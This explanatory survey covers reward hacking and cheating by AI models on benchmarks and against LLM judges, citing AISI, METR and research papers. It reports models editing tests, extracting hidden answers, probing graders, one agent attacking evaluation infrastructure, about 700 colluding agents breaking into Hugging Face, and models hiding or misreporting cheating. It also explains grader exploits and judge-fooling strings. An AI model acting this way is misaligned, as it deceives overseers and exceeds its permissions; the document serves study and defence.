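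Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones in CAISI's records. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the grading script restores the original test files before running them. How often cheating succeeds therefore depends on both what the model tries and how well the evaluator has protected the benchmark. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar pattern. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, first inspected o3's unusually high scores on one set of tasks. Where it found reward hacking, it then examined every run and found far more attempts, many of which had failed.

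### Attempted cheating in the UK's cyber tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The study covers tasks in which a model has to find a flag by hacking a simulated system, within a defined scope and set of rules. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside that scope or broke the rules, whether or not the attempt worked. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

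All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each rate comes from 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 to 3 percentage points. GPT-5.4 therefore probably tries to cheat more often than Mythos Preview on these tasks, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

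AISI used a language model to label the runs. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by testing it on cases that people had identified by hand. This check is sensible, but it covers only the kinds of cheating that people have noticed, so the monitor may miss unfamiliar tricks more often than the estimate suggests. AISI treats its reported cheating rates as lower bounds.

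AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score, and it believes that no model has successfully cheated in the scores it has reported, so the rates don't mean that cheating inflated 8 to 14% of the results. One attempt still set off a security alert. The task was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. AISI says that the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

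Asking the models what they had done did not reliably reveal cheating. They didn't consistently acknowledge it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks could be a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to write any, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

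AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. The study is only weak evidence on the effect of capability, because it covers five models from two companies. Even if more capable models don't cheat more often, their attempts could have greater consequences because they are more likely to succeed.

### Three scores for one model

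METR ran into a more serious problem in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

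METR had to decide how to score these runs, and the choice changed the result enormously:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model attempts six tasks that would each take a skilled person 20 hours. It solves two as intended, cheats on two and fails two. If the cheating runs count as failures, its success rate is 33%, so its time horizon seems to be shorter than 20 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 67% and the horizon seems to be longer. If METR leaves them out, the rate is 50%, but it is based on four tasks instead of six.

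METR wants to know how many of those tasks the model could have solved without cheating, and none of the three treatments measures this. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the model cheats only when it is stuck, but it underestimates a model that takes shortcuts on work it could have done. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it never used. Leaving the runs out would work if cheating were equally likely on every task, but here it removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than a year of continuous work.

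METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. This seems a fair judgement, although it depends partly on scores from the company whose model METR was assessing. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

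METR believes that the cheating rate depends on the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of the tasks, as well as on the model. A clear rule such as "don't inspect the grading code" might therefore give a more useful score. If the model inspected the code anyway, it would clearly be breaking the rule, and the scoring decision would be easier to defend. But because the model could still break the rule, an evaluator would ideally close the loophole and run the task again.

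### Tasks with no honest way to pass

When a program passes its tests, an evaluator may struggle to tell whether the agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this by changing coding tasks so that an agent can pass only by breaking the specification. For example, the refund shop's instructions could say that a return on day 40 gets a half refund, while a test requires a full refund. Any function that passes the test must violate the instructions, perhaps by treating the tested case as an exception.

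The correct score on such a benchmark is zero, so every pass is evidence of cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more often. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, but the two results may not conflict, because the studies used different models and tasks, and AISI counted attempts while *ImpossibleBench* counts passes. A more capable model is better at making an impossible test pass, so its pass rate could be higher even if it tried to cheat no more often than a weaker one.

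A conflict between a specification and a test doesn't always have an obvious resolution. A human programmer who found one might reasonably conclude that the specification was out of date and write code to satisfy the test. It would be unfair to accuse her of cheating unless someone had told her that the specification took priority. She should mention the conflict in either case. An agent that silently adds an exception for one input has done something worse than guess wrong about what the user wants.

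The rates from impossible tasks also don't measure how often an agent cheats when it could succeed honestly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used ordinary programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy. An agent could write the expected answers into its code, as the refund function does, or edit the test files. The paper used hidden tests, LLM judges and a check for edited test files to detect cheating, and compared all three with human review.

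The LLM judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests are good at catching a function like the one above, but a function can also fail them because of an accidental bug, such as the error on day 30. Someone has to read the code to tell why it failed. A developer who only wants working code may not care about the reason, but it matters a lot to one deciding whether to trust the agent with other work.

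Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on longer tasks with more natural shortcuts. An agent could skip a verification step, infer an answer from information stored near the task, or tamper with a scoring function. Cheating rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%, and the highest is the figure Ulurmak and Kurban cite for R1-Zero. These rates are far below those on impossible tasks, as one would expect if models cheat most when they have no honest way to pass. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, also lists evidence that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier routes are closed. The difference between the two benchmarks supports this explanation only weakly, because the models and tasks differ too.

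### Tests that reject correct work

A benchmark can also score a model too low. Suppose a test for the refund function checks for the error message "Invalid date", but the instructions don't specify the wording. A function that prints "Date not valid" fails the test even though it does what the owner wanted. The task in Terminal-Bench that didn't specify where to save a script had the same defect.

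In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

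The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined problems that models often failed. It corresponds to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 have flawed tests. The rest could have other faults. An audit of failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it would miss most tests that are too lax, because those tend to produce passes. To estimate both errors, an evaluator also needs to examine a random sample of solutions that passed.

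Flawed tests become more harmful as models improve. When a model solves only 20% of the problems, many sound ones remain, and a model that programs better will usually score higher. Once models solve nearly all the sound problems, most of the remaining points come from problems where a correct solution can fail. A model can gain those points by matching details of the original solution that the instructions don't mention, and it is more likely to do this if it saw that solution in training. A developer who kept choosing the highest-scoring version would then be unintentionally selecting partly for memory of those solutions, which turns a measurement error into a proxy failure.

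Both kinds of error are hard to remove at once. The shop could add strict tests to stop special-casing, but each added test might require something the owner doesn't care about. It could accept any wording for the error message, but then a function that printed nonsense would pass. The best remedy is often to write instructions that specify everything the tests check. But real bug reports are vague, and a benchmark with complete instructions no longer measures how well an agent handles vague ones.

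### Full marks for no work

Some benchmarks have weaknesses that would let an agent pass nearly every task at once. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, draws on past incidents to identify eight flaws that recur in agent benchmarks. The team turned these into a checklist for designers and built BenchJack, which directs coding agents to look for such flaws. The team had already reported in April 2026 that it could score close to 100% on several agent benchmarks without solving a single task.

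An agent that shares a computer with the grading script can sometimes pass without reading the tasks. If the script calls a program to run the tests, an agent with enough permissions can replace that program with one that always prints "passed". A script can also give full marks by accident if it counts failures and treats an empty list of results as a pass. The release gate that Jeon described had this flaw.

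The Berkeley result shows what a determined attacker could score, not that any published score came from cheating. A company that used such an exploit would probably have produced implausibly high scores, and a reader of the transcripts would notice that the agent had done no work. Partial exploitation is harder to spot, because a model that honestly solves 60% of the tasks and breaks the grader on another 5% has a plausible score of 65%. The Berkeley team also argues that models can find such exploits without training on the benchmark, which fits what CAISI and METR observed.

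Benchmark designers could find the crudest flaws with fairly little effort. They could check that an agent that does nothing scores zero and that an agent that deletes the test files also fails. Grading the final files on a computer the agent never had access to would prevent it from replacing the test program. None of these measures would catch the refund function, because it returns the expected answers without tampering with the grader.

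### How much models differ

Recent measurements suggest that models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in late 2026 with 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The highest rates were 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Fakti.bg gives the same figures.

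The test has only 25 scenarios, each 4% of the total, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scores. Repeating a scenario gives a more precise estimate of how a model behaves in it, but is little evidence of how the model would behave in others. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% may therefore depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose. A gap between 4% and 60% is much less likely to disappear with a different selection.

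A second benchmark gives some support to the broad pattern. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released CheatBench in October 2026. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75% and Grok 78%. If CheatBench included any OpenAI models, they must have cheated at least 39% of the time, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra on Gray Swan's tracker. Those models may have been older, but the two benchmarks could also define cheating differently or tempt models to cheat in different ways, and a developer might have trained against one kind of cheating and not the other.

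Gray Swan has business ties to some of the companies it ranks. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that it provides security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. xAI and Google are also customers and did badly, so commercial ties alone don't explain the ranking. Still, it would be better evidence that OpenAI's lead is real if an outside group ran the same scenarios and got the same result.

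A very low rate of cheating may mean that the model has stopped cheating, or that it has become better at cheating in ways the test doesn't detect. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was so easy to see. If a later model showed much less of it, METR would worry that training had taught the model to avoid detection. A developer can reduce this worry, but not remove it, by testing with methods it has never used in training.

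Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control a model's tendency to cheat, so a business choosing a model should test it with the instructions it plans to use. The model might behave acceptably under clear rules despite a high cheating rate on a public benchmark, or cheat more under a vague prompt than it did under an evaluator's careful one.

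### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published a short report in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Early accounts treated this as an attempt to steal answers. The Decoder's article on AISI's study, for instance, said the models' goal was a benchmark solution, which would make the attack an extreme case of solution contamination. METR instead judged that the agents seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing answer keys. That is closer to grader gaming, because knowing how a scorer works helps an agent produce whatever the scorer accepts.

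It could also have a more innocent purpose. An agent with unclear instructions might want to know what counts as success so that it can do the task properly, much as a student might ask how an examiner will mark an essay. Breaking into another company's systems was unacceptable either way, but the agent's purpose affects how worried one should be about similar agents in ordinary work, where instructions are often unclear and there may be no answer key to steal.

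METR's reading of the motive is tentative. Investigators have to infer motives from what agents did and wrote, and AISI's results show that written reasoning can be missing or uninformative even for actions that plainly break the rules. The 700 agents may also have had different motives. Some could have started the attack to learn about the scorer, while others joined because of requests posted on the board. The incident involved one company's agents in one evaluation, so it doesn't show how often scorers provoke this kind of behaviour.

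If METR is right, protecting the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack. OpenAI could have told the agents more about how it would score their work, which might have made them less likely to try to find out, but a fuller description of the scorer would also have made it easier to game.

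## LLM judges as scorers and as rewards

An LLM judge is harder to inspect than a test suite, which a developer can read to find out exactly what it accepts. The judge's scores depend on a written prompt, but also on preferences from its training that nobody wrote down. Developers still use judges for open-ended assessments, such as whether a refund email explains the decision clearly.

### How a judge produces a score

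Software puts the task and the answer into a prompt, sometimes with a rubric or a *reference answer* known to be correct. The judge then replies, often with a short explanation that ends in a verdict, and another program, the *parser*, finds the verdict and converts it to a number. Some judges score one answer at a time. In *pairwise* judging, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one.

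A badly written parser can produce wrong scores even when the judge is good. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked several judges of maths answers to end with a boxed 1 or 0. One judge put its digit between a pair of tags instead, so the parser had to look for both forms. The parser counted any reply without a readable verdict as a rejection. If it had counted those replies as acceptances, it would have passed every answer that kept the judge from giving a readable verdict.

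A judge can also give a score without writing a verdict. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks the judge whether a final answer is correct and compares the probabilities that it replies "Yes" or "No". This gives a score between 0 and 1, so an answer can score higher by slightly raising the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Developers may also average several verdicts, because verdicts vary between runs.

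With a rubric, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and software combines them. In the formula that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a criterion has a positive weight if the answer should meet it and a negative weight if it shouldn't:

score = (positive weights met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sizes of all weights)

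Suppose the refund shop grades emails on whether they cite the correct policy (weight 5), say when the money will arrive (3), and promise a refund nobody has approved (−2). An email that cites the policy, omits the date and makes no unapproved promise scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. An empty email scores 0.2 because it promises nothing.

### Biases in the verdict

A judge is biased when something that shouldn't matter pushes its verdicts in a consistent direction. These are the main biases that researchers have measured:

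- *position bias*, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt
- *length bias*, a preference for longer answers
- *style bias*, a preference for fluent wording, rich formatting or a particular tone, including a confident one
- *self-preference*, a preference for the judge's own answers, or for answers from models in the same family

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found position bias for every quality it tested. In English comparisons, the judges picked the first-shown answer in both orders 18.9% of the time, and the second-shown answer in both orders only 2.2% of the time. They also tended to prefer longer answers, picking them in 68.7% of cases where human raters called a tie and the judge didn't. This preference varied widely between judges. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than humans did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured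 them by 1.9 points less.

Newer judges are less sensitive to the order of the answers they compare. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They took pairs with a known better answer, changed one irrelevant detail, such as the order of the answers, and counted how many more verdicts flipped than when a judge saw the same prompt twice. They called a judge biased only if they could be confident that the detail had changed at least 5% of verdicts. By that standard, none of the 2026 judges had a position bias.

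Other details still changed the newer judges' verdicts, including an emotional tone and padding or a fake citation added to the better answer. When an addition to the better answer flipped the verdict, the judge had penalized the addition, which is the reverse of the usual length bias. Some of these flips may be fair, since padding does make an answer worse. Still, a developer who corrects for a preference for long answers could increase the bias of a judge that already penalizes them.

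Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each option without generating text, which makes them much cheaper to use as judges. The order of the options affected all eight, but tone affected them most. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

Confidence is a hard cue to remove because it often accompanies knowledge. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that models and human judges often prefer assertive answers, even when those answers are wrong. Self-preference raises a similar difficulty, because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points to work that separates bias from better quality by using tasks with verifiable answers. Quality can't explain a judge's preference for its own answer when that answer is wrong.

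Some biases have simple remedies. Developers can show each pair of answers in both orders and average the verdicts, adjust scores for length, or let the judge reply "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. Averaging over both orders removes a plain preference for one position, but not a preference for a certain tone, because an answer has the same tone in either position.

### Empty answers that win

Some judges have accepted answers with no content. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues showed that giving the same reply to every question could win high scores on benchmarks that used LLM judges. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that many judges accepted a punctuation mark or an opening such as "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

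Lyu and colleagues checked how far this still holds. They submitted such strings as answers to 471 maths problems, and these are the shares that each judge accepted:

| Judge | "{" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier (1.5B) | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B) | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 0% | 1.5% |
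| xVerify (0.5B) | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |

Qwen3.6, from 2026, had stopped accepting almost all the strings except the bracket, and Qwen3.8, from the same year, accepted almost none. Model size isn't the only explanation, because xVerify, a very small model built to check answers, was hardly ever fooled either.

Accuracy on ordinary answers didn't reveal the flaw. R1-Distill-Verifier is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen that its developers trained further to check answers. That training raised its balanced accuracy on real attempts from 93.3% to 97.9%, but the trained judge accepts far more empty answers than the original model does. A normal test set wouldn't include a lone bracket because hardly anyone submits one as an answer, but a model in training might submit one if doing so earns a reward.

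### From a score to a reward

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias term while average true quality stays level or falls. In practice, nobody can observe the terms separately, and training uses only their sum.

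All the training experiments below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model in training, called the *policy*, writes several answers to the same question, and the judge scores each one. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

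Noise mostly slows this process down. If the judge's score randomly varies by 0.1, good and bad answers gain and lose equally often, and the errors tend to cancel over thousands of answers. A bias of 0.1 towards emails that end with "We truly value you" doesn't cancel, because it raises the score every time. If the policy writes the phrase even occasionally, the update will make it more common, whether or not the policy has any representation of the judge's bias.

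For example, a customer returns three items bought on different dates, and the shop owes her $112.50. The policy generates eight answers to calculate the refund. Seven contain incorrect calculations, and the judge rejects them. The eighth consists only of the words "Thought process:", and the judge accepts it. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so their mean is 0.125 and their standard deviation is 0.354. The eighth answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354 = 2.47, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.125 / 0.354 = −0.35.

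Training now makes the empty answer more likely and all seven real attempts less likely, including one that went wrong only in the last sum. The size of the advantage depends on how many answers in the group the judge accepts:

| Accepted answers out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
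| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |

On an easy question where five good answers also pass, the same empty answer has an advantage of only 0.54, less than a quarter as much. If the judge accepts all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Dividing by the standard deviation helps a policy learn from rare successes, since a correct answer that is the only one in its group to pass would also get 2.47, but it also magnifies rare mistakes by the judge.

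### Which biases grow

Researchers need to separate a bias from true quality to see it grow, so Wang and colleagues built a bias into the training reward themselves. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second looked only for a chosen habit. The training reward was the first judge's score, plus 0.5 whenever the habit appeared. The first judge's score alone, which they call the clean reward, served as the gold measure.

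The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The tasks came from VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which consists of medical questions. The rewarded habits were particular words, a polite or reassuring closing, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. The four habits and two sets of tasks made eight training runs.

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases. Wang and colleagues marked the start of each exploit as the step where the training reward had diverged from the clean reward and the habit had become common among high-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

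They then looked for something in early training that could explain the timing. For the first 60 steps, they calculated an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of finding the habit in successful and in unsuccessful answers. It is above 1 if the habit is more common in successful ones. The last column gives each model's score after training on a benchmark for its kind of task, IFBench for VerInstruct and HealthBench itself for the medical questions:

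| Tasks | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Hacking starts (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite closing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

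Within each set of tasks, the policy learned a habit sooner when that habit was associated with good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality incidentally makes such a habit more common, so the policy soon receives the bonus often enough to learn from it. Self-praise appeared mostly in unsuccessful answers, so improving the answers worked against it for hundreds of steps.

The ranking is based on only six runs, and some of the differences are small. The odds ratio for the three-part format was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30, and the latter would put it close to the polite closing. The contrast between self-praise and the other habits is more convincing because it is much larger and appears in both sets of tasks.

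Behaviours that appeared earlier did not do more damage. Without any bonus, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3. The policy that learned polite closings at step 68 lost most of the possible gain but still finished slightly above its starting point. Self-praise appeared last and did the most harm in both sets of tasks. This may be because it was already associated with poor answers, so rewarding it also favoured their other faults.

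Another LLM judge's scores would not have revealed some of this damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers in pairs, the model that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, up slightly from 10.3 before training. The model trained without the bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same habits.

Once a habit started to spread, how fast it grew depended on how easily the policy could produce it. In most runs the habit spread quickly, but the three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly for each habit, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

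These biases were artificial, and 0.5 is a large bonus on a score that runs from 0 to 1. Hacking still occurred with a bonus of 0.3, but it started later. A natural bias may be smaller and mixed with several others. The clean reward also came from a judge, although two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095. The results are therefore better evidence of how a known bias spreads than of how much harm an ordinary judge would do.

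### Which flaw the policy finds first

The odds ratio doesn't measure how often the policy produces a habit. Wang and colleagues think the two runs without hacking are explained by how rarely the policy produced the habit, but they didn't vary that frequency. Lyu and colleagues did vary it when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with whole-number answers, against seven existing judges that could see the reference answer. Their gold measure was a rule-based checker that agreed with human labels on 195 of 200 answers.

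They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as stray symbols, instructions to the grader and bare claims to be correct. Before training, they measured how often the policy wrote each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 answers in each training step to get what they call *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind per step when training begins.

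For example, in one run the judge accepted 61% of answers claiming that advanced algorithms had confirmed the result, and 90% of answers claiming that certain theorems proved it. The policy made the algorithm claim 2.1% of the time and the theorem claim only 0.6%, so their exposures were 3.3 and 1.4. The algorithm claim took hold first, at step 60, although an audit of the judge alone would have identified the theorem claim as the bigger problem.

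On its own, the policy almost never wrote answers of these 14 kinds. They made up only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, and the policy exploited no judge in the three unmodified runs. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on examples that included worthless answers, which made up about a quarter of the examples in most of the main experiment.

A worthless answer took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the kind with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right kind in 6 of those runs, and the policy's frequency alone did in 2. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more runs before training. In six of them, they added only two kinds of worthless answer, which made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure predicted the right kind every time. In the other four, they blocked one kind with a rule, and exposure predicted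 the right kind in three.

This is good evidence that a flaw needs both conditions. Part of this is true by construction, because GRPO can't reward an answer that the policy never writes. The judge xVerify, which accepted almost nothing, also gave the policy nothing to exploit. The more informative result is that the product of two simple measurements predicts which flaw appears first.

Exposure is only slightly better than a simpler audit, which uses the judge's acceptance rate alone, at telling exploited kinds of answer from unexploited ones across different runs. Given one of each, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the acceptance rate. Measuring how the policy tends to answer helps more when a developer has to decide which flaw to fix before training.

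Exposure describes the policy at the start, and training changes the policy, so even a correct prediction doesn't cover what happens later. In several runs, another kind of worthless answer later overtook the first because the judge accepted it more often. Lyu and colleagues tried blocking the winning kind of answer in two runs, but this delayed the first exploitation by only 10 steps in one and 20 in the other.

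All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to these problems and about two thirds of the answers to easy ones. An accepted junk answer therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem that it had on an easy one, consistent with the calculation for the eight answers. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

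The study's main limitation is that the researchers had to plant the behaviour they predicted. The policy was also small, the runs shared a few starting models, and the audit covered only known kinds of worthless answer. Running the audit on a new judge could reveal its weakness for "Thought process:" but miss a weakness that nobody had listed.

### A better judge or a smaller gap

Wrong answers that look like ordinary work are harder to list in advance. Haosen Wang trained policies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, against judges that had no reference answer. The fooled judges mostly accepted fluent solutions with a bad plan or an arithmetic slip, and almost none of the strings that Lyu and colleagues studied. In one solution that Qwen2.5-7B accepted, every step in adding up three people's drawings was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

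Wang studied what determines how badly training fools a judge. One possibility is the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Another is the gap in ability between the judge and the policy, in which case a good judge would become unsafe once the policy caught up. The two possibilities are hard to separate because replacing a judge with a better one also widens the gap. Wang therefore tested twelve pairings of eight judges with policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, including some with similar gaps but different judges.

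These are the results for the 0.5B policy with five of the judges. AUC is the probability that the judge initially scores a correct answer above a wrong one. Acceptance and accuracy come from 200 problems outside the training set, at the start and after 150 steps:

| Judge | AUC | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
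| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |

The *fooled fraction* measures how far the judge has moved from its initial error rate towards accepting every wrong answer. A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later has a fooled fraction of (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

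In every family, the larger judge had the lower fooled fraction. Across families, size predicted the fooled fraction poorly, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Over all twelve combinations, the fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap.

Wang also compared two judge-policy pairs chosen in advance. The judge was about six times the size of the policy in one pair and about five times in the other. Measured by the planned threshold, training fooled the judge in the first pair 3.5 times sooner. If the size gap were what mattered, that judge should have lasted at least as long as the other. A second planned comparison pointed the same way.

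This favours the judge's ability over the gap as the explanation, but doesn't settle the question. With only twelve combinations, the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment barely covers the case that worries people most, where the policy is clearly more capable than the judge. Wang cites work by Kenton and colleagues (2026) in which the judges were weaker than the policy and weakening them further made hacking faster, but that result fits either explanation.

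A further experiment replaced the judge with a perfect reward, based on the correct answers, and left everything else unchanged. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), while no judge produced an average gain above 4 points, even at the best point in training. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even with the perfect reward, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve. However, its accuracy fell a long way under weak judges.

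These results differ from the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues, where optimising for the proxy at first improves true performance and later reduces it. Here the judges gave no detectable help at any stage. They had to reply without writing any reasoning. Without a reference, they also had to rely partly on how plausible an answer looked. A judge that solved the problem first might do better.

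Wang's results also seem to conflict with those of Lyu and colleagues, whose more accurate judge was easier to exploit. But that judge was more accurate because it had extra training in checking answers, and it failed on strings unlike anything in a normal test. Wang used general-purpose models without such training, and the policy fooled them with the kind of answer used to calculate AUC. AUC may therefore help predict whether a judge will accept plausible mistakes, but fail to show whether it will accept stray brackets.

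### The case for judges

The alternatives to an LLM judge are often worse. Fixed rules tend to check only form, as the checklist for the bank's deferrals did, so they can't test whether a refund email would make sense to an annoyed customer. Human raters can judge that, but they are too slow and expensive to score every answer in a training run, and they have their own biases.

A stronger judge can also make training much safer. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they took the rubric criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and counted how many a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

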